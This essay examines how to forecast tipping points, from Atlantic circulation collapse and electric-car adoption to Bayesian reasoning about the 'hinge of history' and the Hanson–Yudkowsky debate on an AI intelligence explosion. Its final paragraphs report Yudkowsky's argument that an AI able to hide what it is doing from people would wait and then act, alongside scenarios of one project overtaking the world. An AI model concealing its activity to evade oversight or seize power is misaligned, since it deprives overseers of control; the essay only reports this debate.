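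Predicting the date of a turning point requires much more precise data than warning that one is approaching. As a simplified example, suppose that a was 0.80 fifty years ago and is 0.85 now. A straight line through these values reaches 1 in 150 years. If the true values were 0.78 and 0.87, the line would reach 1 in 72 years, and if they were 0.82 and 0.83, it would take 850 years.

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) made this objection in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*. When they applied the same method with different datasets and assumptions, the predicted collapse date ranged from 2050 to 8065. They doubted that temperatures in one part of the ocean adequately represent the whole circulation, or that past trends will continue. The old temperature records also have many gaps, and the way scientists fill them can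 change the variance and autocorrelation. The circulation may nevertheless be losing stability, and a collapse by 2095 remains possible.

Longer records would help, but they would have to be very long. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) reports up to 250 years of warning in a climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. Continuous direct measurement of the real circulation began in 2004.

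Other researchers look for a physical change that precedes the collapse. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) found that the statistical signs before a simulated collapse depended on the period analysed. It proposes watching how much fresh water the circulation carries across the southern boundary of the Atlantic. *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026) describes another simulation, in which the Gulf Stream jumped 219 kilometres north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed.

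Such signs are easier to check than a trend in variance, but they are only as reliable as the model that links them to a collapse. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether simulated collapses are true shifts between two stable states or long but temporary responses.

### Electric cars

A few researchers have applied the same statistics to technology, mainly to the switch from petrol and diesel cars to electric ones. They call the signs "early opportunity signals" because this is a tipping point they hope to reach.

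In *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*, Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025) studied adverts on Auto Trader, Britain's largest car-selling website, from 2018 to July 2023. Interest in electric cars jumped on five occasions, after two government announcements about banning new petrol cars, a fuel shortage and two rises in fuel prices. Interest took more than six times as long to fall most of the way back after the June 2022 jump as after the one in November 2020. Autocorrelation and variance also rose over the whole period. When the researchers shuffled the data 10,000 times, fewer than 2 per cent of the shuffled versions showed as strong a rise in autocorrelation.

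They read this as a weakening of the petrol car's hold on buyers' attention, but there are simpler explanations. Interest may have lasted longer in 2022 because fuel can stay expensive for weeks, while an announcement is news for only a few days. The variance could also have risen simply because electric cars became more popular. If daily fluctuations stay at 10 per cent of the electric share, the variance grows 16-fold when the share quadruples.

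Boulton and colleagues also looked at cars by price range and found that interest in some of the cheaper ones rose sharply from around the end of 2022. Most of the warning signs within single price ranges were not statistically significant. They think the rise plausibly came from a fall in prices, as many three-year-old electric cars reached the second-hand market when their leases ended. If so, buyers were each responding to lower prices, and the rise need not have been self-reinforcing.

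The latest and most ambitious study is by Mercure, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence of a cascading positive tipping point towards electric vehicles*. It concludes that a tipping point has occurred or will occur within a few years in the European Union and China, and potentially in the United States. They looked for four things:

- rapid growth in the market share of electric cars and a rapid decline in that of conventional cars
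- rising autocorrelation in the conventional share
- falling costs, with electric cars about to become as cheap as conventional ones
- a growing variety of electric models, while the variety of conventional ones stops growing

Autocorrelation and variance rose strongly before 2020 in China and in the combined figures for Germany, Britain and France. The US market showed no consistent signal and no abrupt fall in the conventional share afterwards. Including a market that didn't tip partly answers the objection of Boettiger and Hastings.

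Other parts of the evidence are less convincing. The researchers cut the data at the start of 2020, knowing that the conventional share had begun to fall sharply then. Each window covered 66 months, half of the series, so the apparently smooth rise in autocorrelation comes from a series with room for only two non-overlapping windows. The variance of the conventional share would also have risen as electric sales grew, for the same reason as on Auto Trader. Stricter EU limits on carmakers' average emissions took effect in 2020 too, which gave manufacturers a reason to sell more electric cars at that time.

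Mercure and colleagues define a tipping point as the moment when electric cars start moving towards dominance in a country without further intervention or changes in policy. They say the US market met the other three criteria, and later sales there provide a partial test of them. The federal government withdrew its purchase incentives in 2025, and US electric-car sales in the first quarter of 2026 were 28 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to newmobility.news' *The point of no return* (2026). Some buyers probably bought early to get the incentives, so one quarter may exaggerate the fall. Even so, the fall suggests that a market can meet those three criteria and still depend on support.

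Europe and China haven't faced a comparable test. In the simulations, electric cars come to dominate there by 2050 under current policies, which is a weaker claim than that they would dominate without those policies. Caithness Business' *Electric vehicles pass tipping point, breaking the link with oil prices* (2026) describes how interest in electric cars surged after the 1973 oil embargo and collapsed when oil became cheaper. Batteries are now far better and more than 85 per cent cheaper than in 2010, so a repeat is much less likely. The International Energy Agency expects sales of 23 million electric cars in 2026, close to 30 per cent of all new cars. Continued growth is therefore a reasonable forecast even without relying on the statistical warning signs.

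### When everything has a tipping point

The University of Exeter announced the study under the headline *'Tipping point' to electric vehicles reached in Europe and China* and called the shift "irreversible". In the same announcement, Mercure said only that it would be "quite hard to reverse". His paper argues that carmakers would find it expensive to go back once they had converted their factories. Yet the Financial Times' *EV ownership at 'tipping point' in many parts of the world* reports that many western carmakers have scrapped electric models and reinvested in hybrids, at a cost of more than $75 billion, so the expense has not always prevented a reversal.

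Researchers use "tipping point" for different things. *Unlocking and accelerating transformations to the SDGs*, a review of research on sustainable development, places it where slow early growth gives way to rapid growth. But an exponential curve has no such point, because it rises by the same percentage every year, and where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph. Forecasts collected by Global Tipping Points, a research project, put the tipping point for medium-sized electric cars at 2024 in Europe, 2025 in China and 2026 in the United States. These are apparently the years when the cars were expected to cost no more than petrol cars. Equal cost removes a barrier, but it doesn't show that each sale leads to more than one further sale. Mercure and colleagues call equal cost necessary but not sufficient.

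The term "tipping point" has so many meanings that tipping points are easy to find. Global Tipping Points' *Positive Tipping Points* lists solar and wind power as already past their tipping points worldwide, and electric vehicles, battery storage and heat pumps as past theirs in leading markets. Manjana Milkoreit, who studies the politics of climate change, warned against overusing the term in *Social tipping points everywhere?* (2023). Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues argued in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* that the phrase oversimplifies very different kinds of change, and asked for more specific language.

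A stricter approach is to ask first whether a system can tip at all. *A method to identify positive tipping points to accelerate low-carbon transitions* proposes checking whether a similar system has tipped before, and whether the feedbacks that drive change could overpower those that resist it. For British electric cars, it cites Norway as a precedent and lists lobbying by established firms among the forces resisting change. These checks can rule out weak candidates, but doing the second properly would require measuring how strong each feedback is.

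### Inventions without a past

Electric cars are an unusually favourable case because they compete with an established product that has years of monthly sales records. The statistical method needs an existing state that keeps recovering from small disturbances, a slow push towards the tipping point and a long series of comparable measurements. Boulton and colleagues note that a very fast push, such as a sudden worldwide ban on petrol cars, could remove any chance of an early signal.

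A first-of-its-kind invention usually meets none of these requirements. Before 1858 there was no transatlantic telegraph traffic to measure, and more variable sailing times would not have shown that a cable was coming. Researchers can monitor the old technology instead, but that helps only if the new one weakens it gradually before replacing it, which an invention can't do before it goes on sale.

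Fermi's reactor was an exception. His group tracked the neutron count, which grew roughly as 1/(1 − k). This was the same kind of warning signal as slow recovery, because the total effect of one disturbance in the slow-recovery model is 1/(1 − a). But the group members were building the reactor themselves and could approach the tipping point one layer at a time, which no outsider could have done.

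## How much proof an exceptional claim needs

Few people can approach a possible turning point in small steps, as Fermi's group did by adding one layer at a time. Most have to combine weaker evidence, such as a fall in price, an expert's opinion or an argument about how an invention works. They can use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely a claim is, if they can estimate how often such claims are true and how much more often each piece of evidence appears when they are true than when they are false.

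Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 in 100 such claims is true, and that a clue appears in 80 per cent of true cases and 10 per cent of false ones. Out of 10,000 claims, 100 are true, and 80 of those have the clue. Of the 9,900 false claims, 990 also have it. A claim with the clue therefore has 80 chances in 1,070 of being true, or about 7.5 per cent.

The calculation is quicker in odds. The clue has a likelihood ratio of 8, so odds of 1 to 99 become 8 to 99. Two more clues of the same strength make them 512 to 99, a probability of about 84 per cent. This works only if the clues are independent, meaning that finding one doesn't make the others more likely, both among true claims and among false ones. If three newspapers repeat the same engineer's forecast, the probability stays near 7.5 per cent. If each later clue has an even chance of just repeating the one before it, three clues raise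 the probability to about 18 per cent.

A missing clue is also evidence. This one is missing in 20 per cent of true cases and 90 per cent of false ones, so its absence multiplies the odds by 2/9. If an advocate looks for six such clues and finds three, the claim has about a 5 per cent chance of being true. An audience that hears only about the three he found will put the chance at 84 per cent.

| Share of such claims that are true | Probability after one clue | Probability after three independent clues | Independent clues needed to pass 50% |
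|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7.5% | 84% | 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 34% | 4 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.008% | 0.5% | 6 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.000008% | 0.0005% | 9 |

Past trends can give a rough starting probability for a claim about one technology. Sempere, for example, estimates a 0.1 per cent chance per year of a big jump. There is no similar basis for the claim that people alive today matter more than almost anyone else in history, and the starting probabilities philosophers have proposed for it differ by a factor of more than a trillion.

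### MacAskill's argument from the size of the future

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "We live during the hinge of history." People who agree usually hold one of two views. Some think humanity is passing through a time of unusual danger, because it can already destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to prevent this. Others expect that someone will soon have a technology, probably an AI more capable than any human, that can permanently set civilisation's values.

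In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) argues that we probably are not. He defines the influence of a time as the expected good that someone could do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time instead of investing it, because he wants to know whether charitable people should spend now or save. At a real return of 5 per cent a year, savings grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so spending now makes sense only if the present offers unusually good opportunities.

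Influence in this sense requires knowledge. A hunter-gatherer whose choice could have changed the whole human future, but who had no way to know it, lived at a pivotal time without being influential. Someone who could have talked Hitler out of politics in 1910, and knew what Hitler would otherwise do, would have been influential even if they never tried.

MacAskill tests the claim that we are among the most influential people who will ever live, for instance in the top million. He starts from the self-sampling assumption, under which we reason as if we had been picked at random from everyone who ever lives. If 100 trillion people are still to come, the chance of being in the top million is 1 in 100 million. If humans settle a small part of the galaxy, there may be a trillion trillion people, and the chance falls to 1 in a million trillion.

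Raising the probability of a claim from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 million. MacAskill notes that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a ratio of about 3. Fifteen independent trials of that quality would have to agree to reach 10 million. The arguments that we live at the hinge of history are informal, and he doubts that they deserve much more weight than one good trial.

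A likelihood ratio of 10 million isn't unusual. Someone who checks a lottery ticket against the winning number gets evidence that strong in a few seconds, because a losing ticket is almost never misread as the winning one. The claim that a given moment is the hinge of history is harder to support, because people can easily come to believe it when it is false.

### When a surprising conclusion suggests a mistake

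MacAskill illustrates this with a pack of cards. Any particular order of 52 shuffled cards has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet a person who deals a jumbled order has no reason to doubt it. If the cards come out sorted by suit and rank, the person should suspect that nobody shuffled them. Both orders are equally improbable after a fair shuffle, but only the sorted one has a plausible alternative explanation.

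Bad reasoning could also plausibly explain why people believe they live at the most influential time. People notice present events more than past or future ones. MacAskill adds that people who want more action against human extinction, himself included, have a motive to overstate the danger. He quotes Li Si, an adviser in the ancient Chinese state of Qin, who urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". Qin did unify China, so Li Si was right that the moment was important, but he had no basis for comparing it with ten thousand ages.

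An earlier version of the argument, MacAskill's post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), quantifies this risk. Suppose that people at the real hinge of history would certainly see convincing evidence for it, and that people in one out of every 100 other centuries would see equally convincing evidence. Such evidence is then 100 times as likely at the hinge as in another century, which raises a starting probability of 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 1,000. MacAskill thinks the true share of other centuries is higher than one in 100, since the Reformation, the early Industrial Revolution and the world wars could all have seemed decisive to people at the time.

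This limit applies to any argument, however persuasive. If equally persuasive arguments turn up in one false case out of 100, the ratio can't exceed 100. Evidence that false cases rarely produce raises the limit. Nobody during the Reformation could point to a weapon able to destroy cities, so an argument that relies on such weapons has led to fewer false alarms than a general feeling that everything is changing. But a narrower description also leaves fewer past cases from which to estimate how often false alarms occur.

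### Whether later people will know better

MacAskill's other argument, which doesn't depend on the starting probability, is that influence has been rising, mainly because knowledge has. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and had no idea how long humanity might last or how to affect its future. That person would have done better to save their money for us to use. Even in 1970, nobody had worked out that a nuclear war could cause a nuclear winter. If knowledge keeps growing, people in later centuries should be more influential than we are.

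He treats this as a question about the value of information. Suppose we have a 60 per cent chance of choosing the right use for some money, our successors would have an 80 per cent chance, and the right use would do one unit of good. We should pass the money on, even if doing so loses up to 0.2 units of value.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that someone deciding whether to spend or invest needs to know the difference between how much good each can do, rather than the trend in influence. If the good people can do by investing has risen just as fast as the good they can do by spending, the rise in influence gives no reason to save.

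Mogensen also finds the line between spending and investing unclear. MacAskill counts time spent winning over more altruists as investment, but treats shaping a society's values in 1600 as a possible example of direct influence. And if influence has always risen, people today are more influential than everyone before them. At least 100 billion people have lived, so by MacAskill's own method the chance of being among the million most influential so far is at most 1 in 100,000.

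A commenter on the 2019 post raised the issue of diminishing returns. The first people to work on a problem usually achieve more per person than those who join later, so founding a field can do more good than enlarging it by 1 per cent. Better knowledge may therefore make a generation more effective while making each additional contribution less valuable. MacAskill's definition of influence concerns additional resources, so he can't infer that influence is rising just because knowledge is.

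### A future that may be short

Mogensen mainly objects to the starting probability. Parfit called the present a dangerous time that humanity might not survive, but MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that a vast number of people will follow us. Mogensen points out that if we knew this version to be true, preventing extinction this century would not be urgent, because we would know that extinction wasn't coming.

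Suppose instead that the number of future people is uncertain. Let N be the number of people living now or later, in millions. The chance of being in the top million is 1/N for each possible N, so the overall chance is the average of 1/N, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the average of N. If N is equally likely to be 10 or a million, the overall chance is about 1 in 20, nearly all of it from the case where N is 10. Dividing 1 by the average of N, which is about 500,000, would wrongly give 1 in 500,000.

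Mogensen supposes a 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. That possibility alone gives a starting probability of about 1 in 77,000, roughly thirteen orders of magnitude higher than 1 in a million trillion.

This starting probability is still low, and nearly all of it comes from a future in which hardly anyone follows us. In a later note on his post, MacAskill said he meant the combined claim that this is the most influential century and that an enormous future lies ahead. His low figure holds for that claim. But people deciding whether to prevent a catastrophe don't know whether an enormous future lies ahead, and their decision may determine whether it does. Fixing the number of future people before working out where we fall among them leaves out the decision's effect on that number.

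### Should the prior favour early times?

The philosopher Toby Ord objected to MacAskill's starting point in a comment on his post. Some events, such as extinction or a permanent lock-in of values, can happen only once. If such an event has the same chance of happening in every century until it occurs, it is more likely to come in an early century than in a late one.

When the chance per century is unknown, Ord starts from Laplace's rule of succession. If something has failed to happen in n periods, and every rate between 0 and 1 initially seemed equally likely, the chance that it happens in the next period is 1/(n + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is 1 in 2,002. Ord prefers to count people instead of years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the next century counts as roughly one period after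 20, and the chance is about 5 per cent. He prefers a variant of the rule, which gives 2.5 per cent.

MacAskill answered that, by the same rule, the first human should have been 50 per cent confident of being the strongest person ever. If only three people ever live, the probabilities the rule gives each of them of being the most influential add up to 3/4, when they must add up to 1. Ord replied that he would use the rule only for events that rule out later ones, or when nobody knows how many people there will be.

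Another participant found a more serious weakness by asking how likely the event was to have happened already. Ord agreed that the probability was "quite high". Under his rule, counting in centuries, humanity had only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting this far without the event.

Someone unsure which starting point is right can use both and adjust the weight on each to fit the evidence. If they begin with equal confidence in each, they can treat the next century as one more period after 20 without a decisive event. Laplace's rule gave a 1 in 21 chance of 20 such periods, while MacAskill's assumptions made them almost certain. The weight on Laplace's rule therefore falls from 50 to about 4.5 per cent, and the combined chance of a decisive event in the next century is about 0.2 per cent. That is thousands of times higher than MacAskill's starting point and about a twentieth of Ord's. MacAskill's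 own estimate, after allowing for everything unusual about the present, was between 0.1 and 1 per cent, though he called it "very made-up".

### Karnofsky on the burden of proof

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, reached a similar figure while defending the opposite conclusion. He gave a 15 to 30 per cent chance that this is the most important century. He took seriously the common reaction that such a claim is "too wild", and tried to express it as a starting probability. When a founder says their start-up will be the next Google, for instance, the natural starting point is the tiny share of start-ups that become anything like Google.

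Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, the chance that any given century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

Karnofsky then argues that this isn't an average century. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, and it already has computers and spacecraft. He thinks it is reasonable to expect a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 1,000 centuries, which gives each century about a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching it. He acknowledges that his claim is still about 100 times higher than this figure. More precisely, going from 1 in 1,000 to between 15 and 30 per cent takes a likelihood ratio of roughly 180 to 430, slightly less than three independent clues with a ratio of 8 each would provide.

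This standard is demanding, but researchers could meet it. Whether Karnofsky does depends on how independent his evidence is. He points out that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, that growth at this rate can't last more than about another 80 centuries, and that AI research is very young. The two facts about growth largely describe the same thing. He has also already used the youth of civilisation to reach 1 in 1,000, so he can't count it again as evidence that raises the figure.

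He also cites a forecast based on little more than how long people have worked on AI and how much effort they have put in. It gave a 20 per cent chance that AI would be able to do all the work of scientific research by 2100. The forecast helps to show that such an AI wouldn't be astonishing. But such an AI could transform the economy without making this century more important than every later one.

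Karnofsky concedes that many people have believed their own cause to be hugely important and that most must have been wrong. He suggests that readers judge whether the arguments for his cause are better. That is a weak safeguard, because the people who read such arguments to the end are mostly those who already find them plausible.

### Tested concepts and new kinds of event

All of these starting points depend on what the present is supposed to resemble. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in a 2008 blog debate, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They disagreed about whether one AI could suddenly become overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10. A single piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11 would raise a probability of 1 per cent to 10, but they still disagreed after months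 of argument because they had different views of what counts as evidence.

Yudkowsky distinguishes three kinds of problem. When each part of a system behaves predictably, as in a rocket, engineers can calculate an outcome that nobody has seen before. When a problem resembles many earlier ones and people tend to be too optimistic, as with most project deadlines, they do better to assume that it will turn out as the earlier ones did. But when the underlying causes change, he thinks past cases are no longer a guide, and people only argue about which ones are similar. They can then at best think through the causes and draw loose conclusions where one side has much stronger support. For example, if engineers thought a million times faster, he would confidently predict that technology would progress faster, but not by how much.

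Hanson answers that whether two things are similar depends on what we want to predict. To work out how hard a hammer hits, we need its length and the weight of its head, but to decide whether to hold it up in a thunderstorm, we need to know that it is long and conducts electricity. Every prediction relies on a few features, so we have to ask which ones have proved useful for that purpose. He favours concepts from the study of economic growth because thousands of researchers have tested them for decades. In his post *Vet Abstractions*, he recommends testing any new concept against examples, and says his main criticism of discussions about AI risk is that people don't do this.

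Yudkowsky replies that people choose the right features by thinking about causes. Hanson had said that the burden of carrying a hammer in a tool kit depends on its volume and weight. A ten-foot pin has little of either, but anyone who pictures putting it in the box can see that it would be a nuisance to carry.

Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't think of a historical case in which reasoning about causes had predicted better than extrapolating trends. The atomic bomb is a good candidate, because Frisch and Peierls predicted it from the behaviour of neutrons and not from any trend in explosives. Their estimate of the uranium needed was far too low, but they were right about the looser conclusion that a bomb was feasible, as Yudkowsky's method would lead one to expect.

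But this success also supports Hanson, because Frisch and Peierls combined familiar parts in a new way. Physicists had already measured neutrons from fission and had used cross-sections for years. Szilard's 1934 argument and Drexler's case for assemblers, by contrast, each depended on a part nobody had yet seen work. Judging by these cases, a prediction about a new kind of event deserves about as much confidence as its least tested step. Yudkowsky nearly says this when he writes that causal models can handle something new if its parts are familiar enough.

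Hanson's approach has the opposite weakness. His concepts have passed many tests on human economies, but his forecast of a new growth mode relies on three or four past transitions, and nobody can test in advance whether the next one will belong to the same class. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series didn't continue, Hanson put the probability of that between a quarter and a half, which leaves him too unsure of the reference class to rule much out with it.

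### Believing a claim and acting on it

Acting on a claim can be worthwhile even if the claim is probably false. Suppose, with invented figures, that a turning point would cause losses of 1,000 if nobody prepared, and that preparing costs 50 and prevents them all. Preparing is then worthwhile if the probability of the turning point is above 5 per cent, so someone who thinks it is 7.5 per cent should prepare. A permanent ban that costs 400 and prevents the same losses would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 40 per cent.

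A cheap test may be better than either. If a perfectly reliable test gives its result in time, people need to prepare only when the result is positive. At a probability of 7.5 per cent, this cuts the expected cost from 50 to 3.75, so the test is worth buying for up to about 46. Frisch and Peierls proposed a test of this kind when they asked the British government to pay at least for separating a small amount of uranium-235.

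MacAskill accepts this distinction. In his 2019 post he wrote that it might be right to spend significant resources on the hinge of history whether its probability is 30 per cent or 0.1 per cent. His doubts matter more for how to divide money between acting now and saving for later.

The reasoning becomes unreliable when the probability is tiny and the stakes are enormous, because almost any claim can then seem to justify action. Hanson imagines a company, UberTool, that plans to develop tools that improve one another, and to keep the improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. Even a very small chance of sharing in the profits might tempt an investor, but Hanson asks what it would take to show that the company has even that chance. An investor who can't tell whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a billion doesn't know whether the investment is worth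 a million dollars or one dollar.

A precaution against a one-in-a-billion danger might also have a one-in-a-billion chance of causing an equally large disaster, for instance by drawing attention to a weapon that nobody had thought of. Without evidence that one of these chances is larger, the size of the stakes is no reason for or against the precaution. MacAskill himself lists the lack of a good theory of tiny probabilities of enormous value among the main gaps in moral knowledge.

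### What a concrete case must state

The practical answer to Hanson's question about UberTool is that the company's founders would have to replace the general story with statements an investor could check one at a time.

| What the case must state | What UberTool's investors need to know |
|---|---|
| Stored potential | Which improvements are within reach but unused, and how much they are worth together |
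| Barrier | What has stopped other toolmakers from making them |
| Amplification | How many further improvements each one leads to, and whether that number holds after the easiest are done |
| Why now | What has changed recently to remove the barrier |
| Why this actor | What UberTool has that its rivals can't buy or copy |
| Substitutes | Who would do the same if UberTool failed, and how much later |
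| Reversibility | Whether rivals, customers or governments could undo its lead |
| Refutation | Which result, by what date, would show that the claim is wrong |

The computer scientist Douglas Engelbart came closest to a real UberTool. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and in 1968 he publicly demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked text. His case for stored potential was strong, and the recent arrival of computers explained the timing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team never became radically more productive. Hanson argues that a few brilliant ideas weren't enough because good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. If he is right, most of the amplification happened outside Engelbart's team.

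The question about the actor needs its own evidence, because a technology can change the world without favouring whoever had it first. According to Hanson, the gap between the best competitor and the rest grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones, when past success makes the next success easier, and when the first to arrive can seize something valuable and defend it easily. The gap shrinks when information leaks, when competitors share standards and when they need each other's products. Yudkowsky agreed with these conditions and added how quickly a competitor can use its output to make further progress. An investor could check most of these conditions before UberTool built anything.

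Not every claim needs all eight statements. Those about the actor and the substitutes are necessary if the claim is that a particular decision will determine the outcome, but not if it is only that a technology is about to spread rapidly. Anyone who asks others to act irreversibly should also explain why a cheaper or reversible step wouldn't do.

The last line of the table ensures that the case can fail. For example, UberTool's founders might predict that the time they need to design a new tool will halve within six months. If 80 per cent of companies with a true claim would manage this, and 10 per cent of those with a false one, success multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 8, and failure multiplies them by 2/9. If the founders would explain a failure as a temporary delay and carry on as before, they can't count a success as evidence either.

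## The dispute over an AI-driven intelligence explosion

The best-known current claim of a tipping point is that AI systems will soon do for AI research what UberTool's founders hoped their tools would do for toolmaking. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any human could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object that an explosion doesn't necessarily follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or a shortage of something AI can't supply, such as computing power, may hold the research back.

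People use "intelligence explosion" for two different claims. The first is that AI might speed up AI research throughout the industry, so that everybody's systems improve faster and faster. The second is that a single project might improve its own system so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world combined. The first could happen without the second.

### A brain in a box

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mainly about the single-project scenario, first in their 2008 blog debate and again in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. Hanson called it a "brain in a box in a basement". In it, a small team writes the right code and switches it on. The system knows almost nothing at first, but within days or weeks it can do more than everyone else put together.

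Hanson and Yudkowsky also agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual revolution in which many people improve many technologies over decades. He expected the economy to grow far faster afterwards but doubted that so much growth would start in one place. Even so, he told the audience in 2011 that Yudkowsky might be right and that "somebody ought to be working on that chance".

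### Engelbart and the share of the work

Hanson's main historical test was Engelbart's team, which never pulled ahead of the industry. Hanson argued that if tools that improve tools could make a small group unbeatable, this team should have come close.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had improved only a small part of the work. A word processor makes typing and revising easier, but most of the effort of writing goes into finding good sentences and arguments, which happens in the brain. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work was typing and revising, an improvement he expected to be worth 20 per cent was worth only 2 per cent.

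Kaj Sotala, who summarised the debate for the book version, gives a general form of the argument. Suppose a system makes one of its components 50 per cent better. The whole system improves by 2.5 per cent if that component accounts for 5 per cent of its performance, and by 25 per cent if it accounts for half.

The next round depends on how much a better system can improve the component. Suppose, for illustration, that each 1 per cent gain in the whole system lets it improve the component by another 2 per cent. If the component accounts for 5 per cent of performance, the first gain of 2.5 per cent leads to a second of 0.25 per cent and a third of 0.025 per cent. The reproduction factor is 0.1, and the total gain never reaches 3 per cent. If the component accounts for half of performance, the reproduction factor is 1, so the first gain of 25 per cent leads to another 25 per cent, and each later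 round is just as large.

Some improvements don't lead to further ones. A compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, may make itself 50 per cent faster by translating its own code. It can do this only once, because a faster compiler is no better at finding improvements.

The same arithmetic explains why it is hard for a small project to outgrow the rest of the world. If a firm creates 1 per cent of the progress it uses, making its own researchers 50 per cent more productive speeds up its total progress by only 0.5 per cent. Engelbart's team bought its chips and electricity from others and couldn't improve either. Yudkowsky thought an AI could escape this limit by doing more and more of the research itself. He also imagined projects that used molecular nanotechnology to make their own equipment, but that adds a second unproven step to the argument, since nobody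 has built Drexler's assemblers.

His answer explains why Engelbart's failure doesn't rule out a self-improving AI, but it doesn't show that such an AI would succeed, because in 2008 nobody could say what share of AI research a machine could do, or how much of what it needed would have to come from outside.

### A few insights or a great deal of knowledge

Yudkowsky cited chimpanzees as evidence that a small change in design can have an enormous effect. Their ancestors and ours separated about five million years ago, too recently for much new machinery to have evolved. Human and chimpanzee brains have almost the same areas, though some of ours are larger. Yet only humans build nuclear power stations. He concluded that a few changes to an almost adequate mind can make it vastly more capable. In 2011 he guessed that AI researchers needed about ten more major insights, and certainly not a thousand.

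Hanson explained the same gap by culture. Once people had language, they could keep what earlier generations had learned, and their knowledge accumulated over a million years. Chimpanzees couldn't copy this knowledge, so they fell behind. He compared a mind to New York. A planner could design a city with better roads and subways and build it in the desert, but few people would move there, because New York's strength is the people and businesses it already has. Likewise, he argued, a newly built AI would have to catch up with everything humanity knows, however elegant its design.

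The comparison with chimpanzees can't settle this, because either a better brain or an ability to accumulate knowledge would have left humans far ahead. If Hanson's explanation is right, the comparison is also a poor guide to rivalry between AI projects, because they can read each other's papers and hire each other's staff.

AI's development since then partly supports both men. Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose staff wrote down common-sense facts by hand, hoping the system would eventually know enough to learn for itself. In 2011 he conceded that it still didn't learn fast. Today's language models acquired far more knowledge by applying a general learning method to text, which fits Yudkowsky's belief in the power of a good design. But the method needed huge amounts of text and computing power, so the result looks nothing like a clever program in a basement. This fits Hanson's claim that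 most successes in AI came when computers became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously.

### Leaks and copies

Hanson expected the first machines as capable as humans to be emulations, computer models of individual scanned brains. An emulation would be worth little while running it cost more than a human worker's wages. Below that cost, the exclusive right to make one would be worth trillions of dollars. This is a sharp threshold, but Hanson expected several teams to approach it at about the same time. News of the first working emulation would attract enormous investment, and he couldn't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain. He therefore doubted that the leading project would be much more than a year ahead.

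Whether a year is a short lead depends on how fast the leader can grow. If it doubled its capacity every month, as Hanson expects of the future economy, it would grow about 4,000-fold before its rivals started. Hanson would have to answer that the leader couldn't grow this fast alone. It would first spend months making its emulation cheaper, while rivals caught up, and then need customers, suppliers and regulators' approval.

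Carl Shulman objected that emulations would make it much easier to keep a secret and act together. A government could scan a few loyal experts and run millions of copies, all with the same aims. It could test the copies for loyalty and regularly replace them with the saved originals. Hanson answered that twins quarrel and that ideological movements split. Both replies rely on human examples, but nobody has observed a million copies of one person. Shulman's point also applies beyond emulations, because ordinary software is just as easy to copy. A developer that can run a million copies of an AI researcher doesn't need to hire a million people who might take its secrets elsewhere.

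### Whether a smaller explosion would come first

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, based a different objection on how technology usually develops. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", he argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build one that is slightly worse. That system would already change the world almost as much, so the economy should speed up in stages. He therefore forecast that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Growth would average about 19 per cent a year over those four years before it reached 100 per cent.

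Christiano also explained the chimpanzee case by arguing that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for usefulness, so their usefulness could jump when something else changed. AI developers try to make their systems useful and will pay for each small gain, so he expected progress in usefulness to be much smoother.

In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI would exist but denied that it would have nearly the same effect. He asked where to find the company that had 95 per cent of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its value. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, added little to earlier AI technology but still broke the trend in performance. Yudkowsky also argued that a small gain in ability could suddenly change an AI's behaviour, because an AI that could hide 95 per cent of what it was doing would have reason to wait, while one that could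 hide everything would have reason to act.

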